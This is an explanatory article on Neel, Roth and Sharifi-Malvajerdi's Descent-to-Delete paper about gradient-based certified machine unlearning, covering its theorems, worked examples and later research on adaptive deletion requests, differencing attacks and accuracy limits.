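# Descent-to-Delete: gradient-based machine unlearning with provable guarantees

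## The problem of deleting data from a trained model

*Descent-to-Delete*, by Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Saeed Sharifi-Malvajerdi, is a theoretical paper about machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it, with less computation than retraining. The three University of Pennsylvania researchers posted it in July 2020, and the published version appeared in 2021 in the proceedings of the conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory. The paper covers convex models, a family of fairly simple statistical models that includes linear and logistic regression. The researchers prove that an operator can answer a deletion request for these models by running a few steps of gradient descent, the standard procedure for fitting a model, and then adding random noise. The resulting model is almost indistinguishable, in a precise statistical sense,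 from one that never used the deleted data. Under suitable conditions, neither the computation per request nor the model's error has to grow as requests accumulate.

In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduce an email that one of them received from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data. By then, researchers had trained thousands of models on the Biobank's records. Deleting the participants' rows from a data file is easy, but it does not change the models already trained on that file.

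The information left in a model after data is deleted can be enough to harm someone. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang describe an attack on a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. An attacker with the model and some demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data.

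Retraining from scratch on the retained data, which is everything outside the forget set (the points to be deleted), removes the forget set's influence by construction, but it can be slow and expensive. Cao and Yang give the example of a malware detector that took over a day to retrain without one bad sample. For large neural networks, Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) estimate in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that retraining can take up to several weeks and cost up to millions of dollars. Deletion requests also tend to arrive one at a time, so an operator who honours each promptly might never stop retraining.

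### Loss functions and gradient descent

Suppose a hospital uses logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, to predict from test results whether a patient has a disease. Patient i contributes a list of numerical test results xᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is +1 for ill and −1 for healthy. The model is a list of weights θ, one for each test, and training means choosing these weights. Multiplying each result by its weight and adding the products gives a score, which a fixed S-shaped curve turns into a probability of illness.

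A loss function measures how badly a given θ fits the data. In logistic regression the loss on one patient is −log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to that patient's true label. It comes to about 0.11 when pᵢ is 0.9, and 2.3 when pᵢ is 0.1. The hospital minimises the average over all n patients, plus a penalty on large weights that goes by the name of a regulariser:

f(θ) = (1/n) Σ (−log pᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

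Here ‖θ‖ is the length of θ as an arrow in space, and λ is a small positive number of the hospital's choosing.

The function f can be pictured as a landscape, with θ as the position and the loss as the height. The gradient ∇f(θ) is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent starts somewhere and repeatedly steps downhill in proportion to the slope, replacing θ with θ − η∇f(θ), where η sets the step size. Each step uses the gradient of the loss on every patient, so a step on n patients takes n gradient computations. Neel and colleagues measure computation by counting these gradient computations.

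How well descent works depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its surface never dips below the surface, which rules out separate valleys where descent could get stuck. A convex loss can still have a flat floor with many equally good minima. A strongly convex loss has an upward curvature of at least m everywhere and therefore a single minimum. A loss is M-smooth if its slope changes by at most M per unit of distance, so a step of sensible size cannot overshoot badly. A loss is L-Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds L, which limits how much any one patient's data can shift the weights.

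The hospital can calculate all of these. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) provides the formulas. If the hospital scales every xᵢ to a length of at most 1, each patient's unpenalised loss has a slope of at most 1 and a curvature between 0 and 1/4. This loss is convex but not strongly convex. The regulariser adds a curvature of λ in every direction, so with λ = 0.05 the hospital gets m = 0.05 and M = 0.30. However, the regulariser's own slope grows with ‖θ‖, so L is finite only if the hospital confines the weights to a bounded region. If it limits ‖θ‖ to at most 10, L is 1.5.

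The same formulas show where a patient's data end up. At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero, and solving for θ there gives

θ = (1/λn) Σ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ

So the trained weights are a weighted sum of the patients' records, and the worse the model fits a record, the more that record counts. Guo and colleagues saw this in a model that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, where oddly shaped digits had the most influence on the weights and typical ones the least. Erasing a patient's row from the database leaves that patient's term in the sum. The hospital can't just subtract the term either, because that changes θ, which changes every other pᵢ and makes all the other terms slightly wrong.

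### What counts as deletion

Deletion can fail even when the updated weights lie very close to the retrained ones. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training point has a feature that no other point shares. Retraining without a point leaves the weight on its feature at exactly zero, so an update that leaves the weight at 0.001 reveals that the point was in the original training data.

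The way out is to add randomness and compare probabilities. Let X be the random output of the unlearning method and Y the random output of retraining. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ, and Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ S] + δ.

When ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, e^ε is about 2.718. If retraining gives the hospital a model with a weight above 2 on blood pressure in 10% of runs, the unlearning method must then do so in between 3.7% and 27.2% of runs. If retraining can never produce some outcome, unlearning may produce it with a probability of at most one in a million. Ignoring δ, an observer who starts with even odds on whether a model came from unlearning or retraining can end up at most 73% sure, which is a fairly loose standard. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%, barely better than a coin toss. Unlearning with a proof of this kind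 is called certified unlearning.

The inequality comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that a training algorithm's output barely depends on any one person's data, whether or not that person asks for deletion. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use it, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The mathematics is the same, but the things under comparison are different:

- Differential privacy compares a model trained with a person's data to a model trained without them.
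- Unlearning compares a model trained with the person's data and then updated to a model trained without them.

Guo and colleagues point out that a differentially private model needs no update after a single deletion, since it was already close to the model trained without that person's data. They add that this is rarely enough, because covering many deletions takes more noise, which lowers accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, with ε around 0.1 and an allowance for ten deletions, a fully private network classified 22.7% of digits correctly, while a network with private lower layers and a final layer designed for deletion reached 71.2%.

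Conversely, deletion does not guarantee privacy. Retraining from scratch deletes a person's data perfectly but does nothing to hide the data of the people who remain. Ginart and colleagues observe that even an algorithm that published its entire dataset could support deletion. The deletion guarantee also covers only one model at a time, so someone who has the models from before and after a deletion may learn about the deleted person by comparing them.

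Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) argue in *Machine Unlearning* that a deleted point should have zero influence, whereas an approximate standard with any ε above zero allows a little. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of deletion. A small ε nearly achieves the aim of stopping an observer from detecting the person, but it may not be enough if a regulator reads "erase" literally. Mercuri and colleagues found the regulations unclear on which guarantee an operator needs.

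### Earlier methods

Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. Their main method works for algorithms that use the training data only through a few totals. A naive Bayes malware detector, for example, needs only counts, such as how many malicious files contain a certain feature. To delete a file, the operator subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the model, which gives exactly the same result as retraining. This took under a second for the detector, compared with more than a day for retraining.

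Logistic regression has no such fixed totals, as the sum above shows. For algorithms that work in repeated steps, Cao and Yang proposed resuming from the trained state on the retained data, since one deletion usually leaves the model only slightly off its minimum. In a detector of malicious PDFs, retraining took 42 steps on average, compared with 2.4 for resuming. *Descent-to-Delete* uses the same core idea five years later. Cao and Yang's method gives no statistical account of the distance left when descent stops. They judged completeness by whether the updated and retrained systems made the same predictions, but a model with a telltale weight of 0.001 could easily pass that test. Neel and colleagues add that a deterministic notion of deletion can apply only to very structured problems.

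Ginart and colleagues supplied the statistical definition: after a deletion, the model should have the same probability distribution as a retrained one. In an appendix, they relaxed this to an approximate version that bounds the ratio of probabilities in one direction only. Guo and colleagues, and later Neel and colleagues, use the two-sided form above. Ginart and colleagues' algorithms are for k-means, which sorts data into clusters around central points, a task very different from the hospital's problem. One algorithm rounds the centres to a coarse grid, so that removing a single point seldom changes them, and retrains when it does. Another splits the data into parts, clusters each part and merges the results, so that a deletion affects only one part and the merge. In tests with 1,000 deletions from each of six datasets, the algorithms were 2.2 to 584 times faster than retraining. But the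 bound on the rounding method's total time grows with the square of the number of deletions, so the average time per deletion can rise as deletions accumulate.

Guo and colleagues handle logistic regression with a Newton step, which uses the loss's curvature as well as its slope. If the loss is an exact parabola with a slope of 0.02 and a curvature of 0.1 at some point, its minimum is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 away, and one step reaches it. With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix H and the step becomes H⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the slope of the deleted patient's loss. For least-squares regression, the loss is an exact parabola, so the step lands on the retrained model. For logistic regression, it lands slightly off, leaving a slope of at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)) in the total loss. To hide this remaining slope, the operator adds a random linear term to the loss during the original training.

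Each deletion leaves some error, however, and the errors accumulate. After T deletions, the worst-case bound is about T times as large, and the operator must retrain once the total exceeds what the random tilt can mask. Operators who accept lower accuracy can retrain less often. A scene classifier built on features from a public network could handle over 10,000 deletions before retraining, each taking about 0.4% of the retraining time, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. That would be a reasonable trade-off for many operators. Inverting H also limits the method, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of weights.

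Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method for neural networks, whose losses are not convex, called SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"). The operator divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Within each shard, the operator adds the data to training slice by slice, saving a copy of the model before each slice. To delete a point, the operator returns to the copy saved just before that point's slice was added and retrains only that shard's model from there.

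With 20 shards of 50 slices each, their formula gives a best case of 510 times faster than full retraining for a single request. The speed-up is much smaller for real batches, because the requests fall in different shards. Retraining was 4.63 times faster for eight deletions from a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster for 18 from a set of house-number images, with accuracy losses below two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large and varied image collection, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions. Small shards also produced weak models there, and accuracy fell by 19 points until the team started from networks already trained on other data. The gain from sharding disappears once requests reach about three times the number of shards.

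Neel and colleagues also objected that SISA met a weaker criterion, which required only that the final model could have come from retraining. The December 2020 version of the SISA paper requires identical distributions, so the objection may fit only the earlier text. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still builds on the method to avoid full retraining.

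A company with millions of users keeps receiving deletion requests while new users' data arrive. Earlier methods handled only deletions, and they needed more computation or became less accurate as deletions accumulated. Neel and colleagues wanted a method that could handle additions and deletions in any order, indefinitely, without its error growing. It also had to finish each update before the next arrived, using a fixed number of gradient computations per update.

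## The algorithms and what the paper proves about them

Neel and colleagues meet these requirements by resuming descent from the last model, as Cao and Yang did, and then adding noise. The basic method, which later papers abbreviate as D2D, works as follows:

1. Start anywhere in a bounded region of possible weights and run T steps of gradient descent on the full dataset, with a step size of 2/(m + M). If a step leaves the region, move to the nearest point inside it.
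2. Save the resulting weights. Add Gaussian noise (a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ) to each weight of a copy, and publish the copy.
3. When a request arrives, delete the point from the dataset, or add it if the request is an addition.
4. Run I more steps on the new dataset, starting from the saved weights.
5. Save the new weights, add fresh noise to a copy, publish it and wait for the next request.

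The operator therefore has two versions of the model. It publishes the noisy version and keeps the noiseless weights secret as the starting point for the next update. The basic guarantee covers only the published model. After any number of updates, that model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the one the operator would have published after retraining from scratch, which here means running steps 1 and 2, including the noise, on the retained data.

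Neel and colleagues call a stronger guarantee perfect unlearning, which requires both the published model and everything the operator stores to be indistinguishable from what retraining would have produced. They also classify methods by how the computation per update grows with the number of past updates at a fixed accuracy. It grows at most logarithmically in strong unlearning and polynomially in weak unlearning.

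### Why the errors do not build up

Theorem 3.1 gives the guarantee for the basic method when the loss on each point is m-strongly convex, M-smooth and L-Lipschitz. The proof uses a bound on the sensitivity, which is how far one request can move the minimum. At the minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the n individual losses sum to zero, so the gradients of the n − 1 retained points sum to minus the deleted point's gradient, which has size at most L. The average gradient over the retained points therefore has size at most L/(n − 1). Since the curvature is at least m, the new minimum is at most L/(m(n − 1)) away. An addition moves the minimum by even less.

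The paper's sensitivity lemma sets the limit at 2L/(mn), which covers both cases. The limit grows as the dataset shrinks, so Neel and colleagues assume the dataset never falls below half its original size n. One request can then move the minimum by at most 4L/(mn).

The second ingredient is a standard fact about gradient descent. On an m-strongly convex, M-smooth loss, the distance to the minimum after each step is at most γ = (M − m)/(M + m) times the distance before it. After I steps, the distance is at most γ^I times the initial distance.

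Every request adds up to 4L/(mn) to the distance, and every round of descent multiplies the total by at most γ^I. The latest request therefore contributes at most γ^I · 4L/(mn) to the remaining distance, the one before it γ^(2I) · 4L/(mn), and so on. However many requests there have been, this series adds up to at most

r = (4L/(mn)) · γ^I/(1 − γ^I).

Checking a single update gives the same result. If the saved weights lie within r of the old minimum, they lie within r + 4L/(mn) of the new one. After I gradient steps, this bound shrinks to γ^I · (r + 4L/(mn)), which equals r. Guo and colleagues' Newton updates don't shrink old errors this way, so their operator must eventually retrain.

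Retraining also stops slightly short of the minimum. If D is the width of the allowed region, then

T = I + ln(Dmn/(2L))/ln(1/γ)

steps are enough to bring retraining within r as well. The updated and retrained weights both lie within r of the same point, so they are at most 2r apart.

Noise has to hide this last gap. Two bell curves whose centres are 2r apart satisfy the (ε, δ) condition if their standard deviation is

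σ = √2 · r / (√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √ln(1/δ)).

This completes the proof, which holds for any sequence of additions and deletions, whatever its length or order. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, by Gupta, Jung and colleagues, addresses the separate question of requests that depend on models already published.

### A worked example

Take L = 1, M = 1, m = 0.25 and D = 4, with n = 10,000 people, d = 100 weights, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Then γ = 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, and one request moves the minimum by at most 4/2,500 = 0.0016.

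With I = 5, γ^I is about 0.078, so r is 0.0016 × 0.078/0.922, or about 0.000135. The updated and retrained weights are at most 0.00027 apart. The denominator in the formula for σ is about 0.132, which gives noise of about 0.0014 per weight. The two bell curves are then more than five times as wide as the distance between their centres. Other values of I give the following results:

| Steps per update (I) | Steps to retrain (T) | Noise per weight (σ) | Limit on average extra loss from noise |
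|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.0014 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 27 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 |

The last column is Mdσ²/2, which applies if the minimum lies inside the allowed region. Each extra step multiplies the noise by roughly 0.6, so improving accuracy takes few extra steps.

The saving over retraining is more modest, at about 17 steps per update whatever the value of I. This makes an update 4.4 times faster than retraining at I = 5 and 2.7 times faster at I = 10. The saving grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so an update on a dataset ten times larger would save between four and five more steps.

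The noise required depends heavily on the curvature m. The hospital's logistic regression has m = 0.05, M = 0.30 and L = 1.5, and its weights lie in a region 20 wide. With 10,000 patients, 100 weights and the same ε and δ, γ rises to 0.71 and five steps require noise of about 0.029 per weight, about 20 times more than above. The hospital needs 14 steps to reduce the noise to 0.0014 per weight.

### Perfect unlearning

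An operator who doesn't want to keep a secret state can save only the noisy published model and start the next update from there. Gradient descent must then undo the old noise as well as follow the minimum, and the noise adds far more distance than the minimum's movement. In the worked example, noise across 100 weights has a typical total length of about 107r. Unless each update's steps shrink distances by a factor of more than about 107, the error and the noise it requires both grow with every update. Nine steps shrink distances by a factor of 99 and ten by a factor of 165, so the operator needs at least ten steps per update. With a secret state, even one step gives a valid guarantee, though it requires a lot of noise.

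Theorem 3.2 proves that this approach works if the operator runs enough steps. The minimum number of steps grows with the logarithm of √d/ε, because more weights or a stricter guarantee mean more noise to undo. It also grows slightly with the number of updates, because over a long sequence some draw of noise will be unusually large and take more steps to undo. This second kind of growth is like the logarithm of a logarithm, so the method still counts as strong unlearning, and the growth would be hard to notice in practice.

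### Losses that are convex but not strongly convex

Without a positive m, the argument fails at the start, because the minimum may move a long way after one deletion or may not be unique. Neel and colleagues restore the curvature by adding a regulariser, (m/2)‖θ‖², to each loss. Because they measure accuracy on the original loss, the regulariser becomes a source of error. It pulls the weights towards zero and can raise the original loss by an amount proportional to m.

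A small m therefore distorts the model less but requires more noise. The minimum can move by an amount proportional to 1/(mn). When m is small, I steps of descent reduce the remaining distance only to about 1/(mI) times that amount. The noise per weight is then proportional to 1/(εm²nI), and its effect on the loss is proportional to d/(εm²nI)². Setting this effect equal to m gives the best choice up to constants, m = (√d/(εnI))^(2/5). The error in Theorem 3.4 is of the same order. This is strong unlearning because I stays fixed.

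For strongly convex losses, the error falls exponentially with I, but here ten times as many steps reduce it only by a factor of about 2.5.

Theorem 3.5 gives a weak version with a lower error for the same I, of order (√d/(εn√I))^(1/2). Its proof allows the distance to the minimum to grow in proportion to i, the number of updates so far, instead of relying on descent to shrink old errors by a fixed fraction. After T steps of gradient descent on any smooth convex loss, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times D²/T, where D is the starting distance to the minimum. Running i² · I steps at update i therefore cancels the growth, but the hundredth update then needs 10,000 times as many steps as the first.

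There seems to be little reason to choose the weak version for a long sequence of requests. With d = 100, n = 10,000, ε = 1 and I = 1, and ignoring constants, its error is about 0.032, compared with 0.063 for the strong version. But the weak version needs nine steps at its third update, and with nine steps the strong version's error falls to about 0.026.

### The distributed version

The methods so far use the whole dataset at every step, even though the request concerns one point. The distributed version focuses its updates on the parts of the model that the point affected. Like SISA, it trains separate models on separate parts of the data, but it averages their weights instead of taking a vote and updates the affected models by continuing gradient descent.

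The operator first draws a bootstrap sample, a random sample with replacement, so the same person can appear several times. The sample has n^ξ entries, where ξ is between 1 and 4/3. The operator splits the sample into about n^(ξ/2) equal parts, fits a model to each, averages the models and adds noise before publishing the result.

To delete a person, the operator refills each of that person's places with a random draw from the retained data. To add a person to a dataset of n people, the operator gives each place to the newcomer with probability 1/(n + 1). This is a form of reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of a changing dataset. After every request, the sample has exactly the same distribution as a freshly drawn one, and the parts stay the same size even if an adversary chooses whom to delete.

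With ξ = 1 and n = 10,000, there are 100 parts of 100 places each, and a person appears in one place on average. A full step on the dataset takes 10,000 gradient computations, as many as 100 steps on a single part. In general, the gradient computations needed for I full steps are enough for about I · n^((4 − 3ξ)/2) steps on the affected parts. At ξ = 4/3 the advantage disappears, because each person appears in too many parts.

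Averaging introduces an error of order 1/n^ξ, which more gradient descent cannot remove. The error bound in Theorem 4.5 adds this to the error from noise, and the theorem also assumes that the loss's curvature changes smoothly. The distributed version helps only if the averaging error is smaller than the noise error it avoids. Ignoring constants, this means d · γ^(2I) must exceed ε² · n^(2 − ξ). Since ξ is at most 4/3, the right-hand side is at least 464 for n = 10,000 and ε = 1. With γ = 0.6 and one step per update, the model would need at least about 1,300 weights. The method therefore suits models with many weights and operators who can spare little computation for each request.

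The following table condenses the paper's own summary of its results. The errors leave out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Method | Loss | Type of unlearning | Steps at update i | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (Theorem 3.1) | Strongly convex | Strong, secret state | I | γ^(2I) · d/(εn)² |
| Perfect (Theorem 3.2) | Strongly convex | Strong, perfect | I plus a log log i term, with I large enough to undo the noise | γ^(2I) · d/(εn)² |
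| Regularised (Theorem 3.4) | Convex | Strong, secret state | I | (√d/(εnI))^(2/5) |
| Regularised (Theorem 3.5) | Convex | Weak, secret state | i² · I | (√d/(εn√I))^(1/2) |
| Distributed (Theorem 4.5) | Strongly convex, smoothly varying curvature | Strong, secret state | Same gradient budget as I full steps | γ^(2I · n^((4 − 3ξ)/2)) · d/(εn)² + 1/n^ξ |

The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how loose these worst-case bounds are on real data. Chris Waites, a co-author of *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, published code that runs Descent-to-Delete on logistic regression.

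### Are the published models differentially private?

The introduction to the July 2020 preprint also claims that the published models are themselves (ε, δ)-differentially private. This claim doesn't follow from the theorems, and it is false in general for the basic method.

D2D adds too little noise for strong differential privacy, which requires hiding the whole distance that one person's data can move the model, up to 2L/(mn) by the paper's lemma. D2D's noise has to hide only the gap between updating and retraining. That gap shrinks as I grows, so more descent makes the unlearned model more accurate but gives the people in the data less privacy. In the worked example, one person can move the minimum by up to 0.0008, and hiding that at ε = 1 takes noise of about 0.0043 per weight. D2D adds 0.0014 at I = 5 and 0.0001 at I = 10. By the same formula, those amounts guarantee only ε ≈ 3 and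 ε ≈ 70 respectively, and the second is practically no protection.

In an extreme case, the algorithm adds no noise. Suppose the model is a single number θ and the loss on each person is half the squared distance between θ and that person's value. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so m = M and γ = 0. One gradient step lands exactly on the average of the data, σ is zero, and the operator publishes that average. As long as the data are bounded, this example meets all the assumptions of Theorem 3.1, and the unlearning is exact because retraining would give the same number.

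Now suppose the data are 10,000 salaries with an average of 50,000, and after one deletion the average is 49,995. Anyone who saw both averages can compute 10,000 × 50,000 − 9,999 × 49,995 to find that the deleted salary was 99,995. Releasing even one exact average violates differential privacy, because someone who knows the other 9,999 salaries can work out the remaining one. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, describe the same "differencing attack" on exact sums and note that it works under any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies.

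The unlearning theorems still hold because their proofs don't use the privacy claim. The preprint hasn't been revised to correct that claim. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention differential privacy.

An operator who wants both properties can scale the noise to the sensitivity, which lowers accuracy. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari et al., 2021) compares unlearning with private learning for convex losses. Its unlearning algorithm can handle on the order of n/d^(1/4) deletions, while private learning in general guarantees only n/d^(1/2). With 100 weights, and ignoring constants, these limits are about a third and a tenth of the dataset.

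A deletion can also expose someone who never asked for one. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a median. If five people are aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the published median is 40. When the 60-year-old leaves, the median becomes 30 (taking the lower of the middle two), which is another person's age. They also construct a task that an algorithm can solve with differential privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. Under perfect retraining, an attacker who controls a few records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost all the others. The number of records the attacker needs can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. The task is artificial and very different from logistic regression, and Cohen and colleagues say that their attack doesn't make existing unlearning algorithms bad. Some of those algorithms also satisfy the new definition they propose, which limits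 what deletions can reveal about the people who stay.

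## What later proofs and experiments showed

The definitions behind Theorem 3.1 assume that deletion requests don't depend on the published models. In practice, requests may often be adaptive, meaning that they do depend on those models. For example, if security researchers show that a model exposes the members of some group, many of those people may ask to have their data deleted.

### Adaptive requests

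Gupta and colleagues, including all three *Descent-to-Delete* authors, showed in 2021 that adaptive deletion requests, which depend on the published models, break SISA. Their attacks worked on two SISA variants that match retraining exactly when requests are not adaptive.

In a simplified version with two shards, someone who can tell from the published predictions who is in the first shard gets all of those people to request deletion. The first shard is now empty, and the second holds, say, 100 people. Retraining would split those 100 people at random and leave the first shard empty with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. SISA fails here because it splits the data only once, at training, and the published models reveal something about that split.

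The basic D2D algorithm's guarantee still holds even if old noise influences whom a requester picks, because the proof relies only on noise that the operator draws after each request. Old noise never enters the secret weights, which stay within r of the minimum whichever requests arrive, and fresh noise hides the remaining gap.

The distributed algorithm has no such guarantee, because it keeps the bootstrap sample it drew during training. When a person is deleted, the algorithm refills their places in the sample. The result has the same distribution as a fresh sample only if the choice of person didn't depend on the original sample. Someone who could infer which people appear several times could delete them all, leaving a sample with fewer repeats than a fresh one.

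Gupta and colleagues also give a general way to extend guarantees against fixed requests to adaptive ones. It works if the published outputs are differentially private with respect to the algorithm's random draws, rather than its training data, and it makes ε and δ somewhat larger. The extended guarantee limits how much more likely unlearning can make any outcome than retraining would, but not how much less likely. In their experiments, less noise than the theorem requires was enough to stop the attacks.

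### Leaks that retraining does not prevent

Gupta and colleagues kept retraining as the standard. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, argue that under adaptive requests even exact retraining can reveal a deleted record. In their example, the model is the sum of the data, and an attacker wants to know whether one record is −1 or 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number requests deletion; otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

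| | If the record is −1 | If the record is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | −2, −1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 |
| Published sum | −1 | 1 |
| Records that leave | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |
| New sum | 2 | −2 |

The record is deleted in both cases, and the new sum is exactly what retraining would give, but it still reveals which number the record was. An attacker who knows how people react can learn this without seeing the first sum or the requests. In a longer construction, the attacker can use the model published after the tenth request to identify the record that request deleted, with a probability of over 99%. D2D is open to similar leaks because, with the squared loss from the salary example, it publishes exact averages, and people can react to those as they can to sums.

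Chourasia and Shah also object to secret state, even when requests don't depend on the released models. The unlearning guarantee limits what each release reveals, but an attacker can combine many releases. Suppose an operator secretly remembers whether a deleted person was ill and attaches to every later model a random bit that gives the right answer 52.5% of the time. With retraining, the bit would be a fair coin toss. Each release satisfies the guarantee at ε = 0.1, but after 10,000 releases about 5,250 bits are right, and a majority vote almost certainly reveals whether the person was ill. Chourasia and Shah prove that an algorithm with this kind of flaw exists for every ε above zero.

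After a deletion, each step of descent on the retained data shrinks the deleted record's remaining trace in D2D's secret weights by a factor of at least 1/γ. In the worked example with five steps per update, each release contains at most about a thirteenth of the trace in the one before, while the noise stays the same size. The later releases together therefore add almost nothing to what the first one reveals. This argument applies only when the loss is strongly convex and requests don't depend on the published models.

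Chourasia and Shah address this by keeping no secret state and making every model differentially private for the people still in the data. If no model reveals much about any one person, other people's requests can't depend much on that person's record. Their definition also drops the comparison with retraining and requires only that the updated model resemble the output of some procedure that never used the deleted record or any request influenced by it.

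They prove that an algorithm with a deletion guarantee ε₁ against fixed requests and a privacy guarantee ε₂ has a deletion guarantee of ε₁ + pε₂ against a requester who has seen p earlier models. Both guarantees use a variant of differential privacy based on Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Their algorithm is a form of D2D that adds noise at every gradient step and continues from the noisy model. The number of steps needed for deletion grows with the logarithm of ε₂/ε₁, regardless of how many records are deleted at once.

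The original definition still has much in its favour. Chourasia and Shah note that their definition generalises it when requests don't depend on the published models. They also list a variant of D2D that needs no secret state, so an operator can avoid keeping one without giving up retraining as the standard. In the sums example, the information leaks through other people's decisions to leave, so nothing the operator does to the deleted record can stop it. The operator would have to publish less about everyone from the start, which would reduce accuracy. The example seems a better argument for adding privacy to deletion than for abandoning retraining as the test of deletion.

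### Guarantees for a whole sequence of releases

Theorem 3.1 compares each published model separately with its retrained counterpart. But an observer who collects every model can compare whole sequences, where small differences add up. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) therefore requires the entire sequence to be hard to distinguish from a sequence of retrained models with the same kind of noise, even under adaptive requests.

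They use a number μ to measure how hard it is to tell the two sequences apart. This must be at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single draw came from, when both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. With independent noise, the squares of μ add up over releases, so 100 releases at μ = 0.1 give μ = 1 for the sequence. To keep the total fixed over J equally treated releases, the operator needs J times the noise variance of a single release.

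Kuang and Xia's method needs somewhat less noise. After each request, it takes one Newton step from the original model to account for all deletions so far. The operator retrains once deletions exceed a cap of J. The bound on the step's error grows with the square of the number of deletions, so it is small for early releases. The squares of these bounds add up to about J⁵/5, compared with J⁴ for the last release alone. Independent noise therefore needs about J/5 times the variance that a single release would need. For 100 deletions, that is 20 times the variance, or about 4.5 times as much noise per weight.

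Dependent noise avoids almost all of this. The operator keeps the old noise and adds a small amount of new noise at each release. Someone who has the previous model then learns only from the change in the error, which is much smaller than the error itself. The bounds on these changes add up to about the bound on the final error, so the worst-case variance is about the same as for a single release.

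This result certifies Newton updates, not D2D, but the arithmetic for independent noise applies to both. Across 100 releases, D2D's gap of 2r becomes a combined gap of up to 20r, so certifying the sequence takes ten times the noise. In the worked example, with five steps per update, the noise rises from 0.0014 to 0.014 per weight. With ten steps per update, the sequence needs only about 0.001 per weight. In general, the operator can keep the noise steady by adding steps in proportion to the logarithm of the number of releases, which still counts as strong unlearning.

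Every new request creates a new gap between the updated and retrained weights. Evidence that the operator updated the model instead of retraining it can therefore accumulate even as the trace of each deleted record disappears.

### The best possible accuracy

Neel and colleagues measure error on the training data, but a hospital cares more about future patients. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, study the average extra loss on new data after a worst-case deletion of k records. They prove that the lowest error any certified method can achieve, however much computation it uses, is of order

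1/n + (k/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)),

up to constants and a factor of M/m. The 1/n is the usual error from learning from a limited sample, and the rest is the price of deletion. Retraining has an error of order 1/n + (k/n)², so it is statistically optimal until ε is of the order of d, the number of weights. Allowing a positive δ doesn't help.

To see why deletion must reduce accuracy, suppose the task is to estimate an average from 10,000 records, of which about 20 point in some unknown direction and the rest are zero. A request to delete 100 records can almost certainly remove all the nonzero ones. The retained data are then all zeros whatever the direction was, so a method that passes the retraining test must give similar answers for every direction, and most of those answers will be wrong.

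With n = 10,000 and k = 100, both 1/n and (k/n)² are 0.0001, so deletion roughly doubles the error of retraining. The following table uses d = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0, and ignores constants. An error near or above 1 means the bound is too weak to be useful.

| Method | Error for k = 100 | Error for k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, no update | 1 | 100 |
| One Newton step with noise | 0.0003 | 1 |
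| Retraining | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| Best possible | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |

Certified methods can clearly beat retraining only when the guarantee is very loose. At ε = 100, the exponential factor falls from 0.98 to 0.14, but the guarantee lets probabilities differ by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰. When ε is much larger than d, Regehr and colleagues' optimal algorithm usually returns a model close to the original, which was trained on all the data. The algorithm gains accuracy by keeping much of the influence that the deletion was meant to remove.

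They also correct an earlier accuracy proof for a method that, like D2D, descends from the trained model and then adds noise. With enough descent and little enough noise, this method matches retraining's error rate. So for any ε that offers real protection, starting at the trained model saves only computation.

### Stochastic gradients and neural networks

D2D computes the gradient on the whole dataset at every step, which is impractical for large neural networks. Engineers usually train these with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch. Unlearning researchers routinely use a stochastic form of D2D as a baseline, which they call "finetuning", but Neel and colleagues' proofs don't cover this form.

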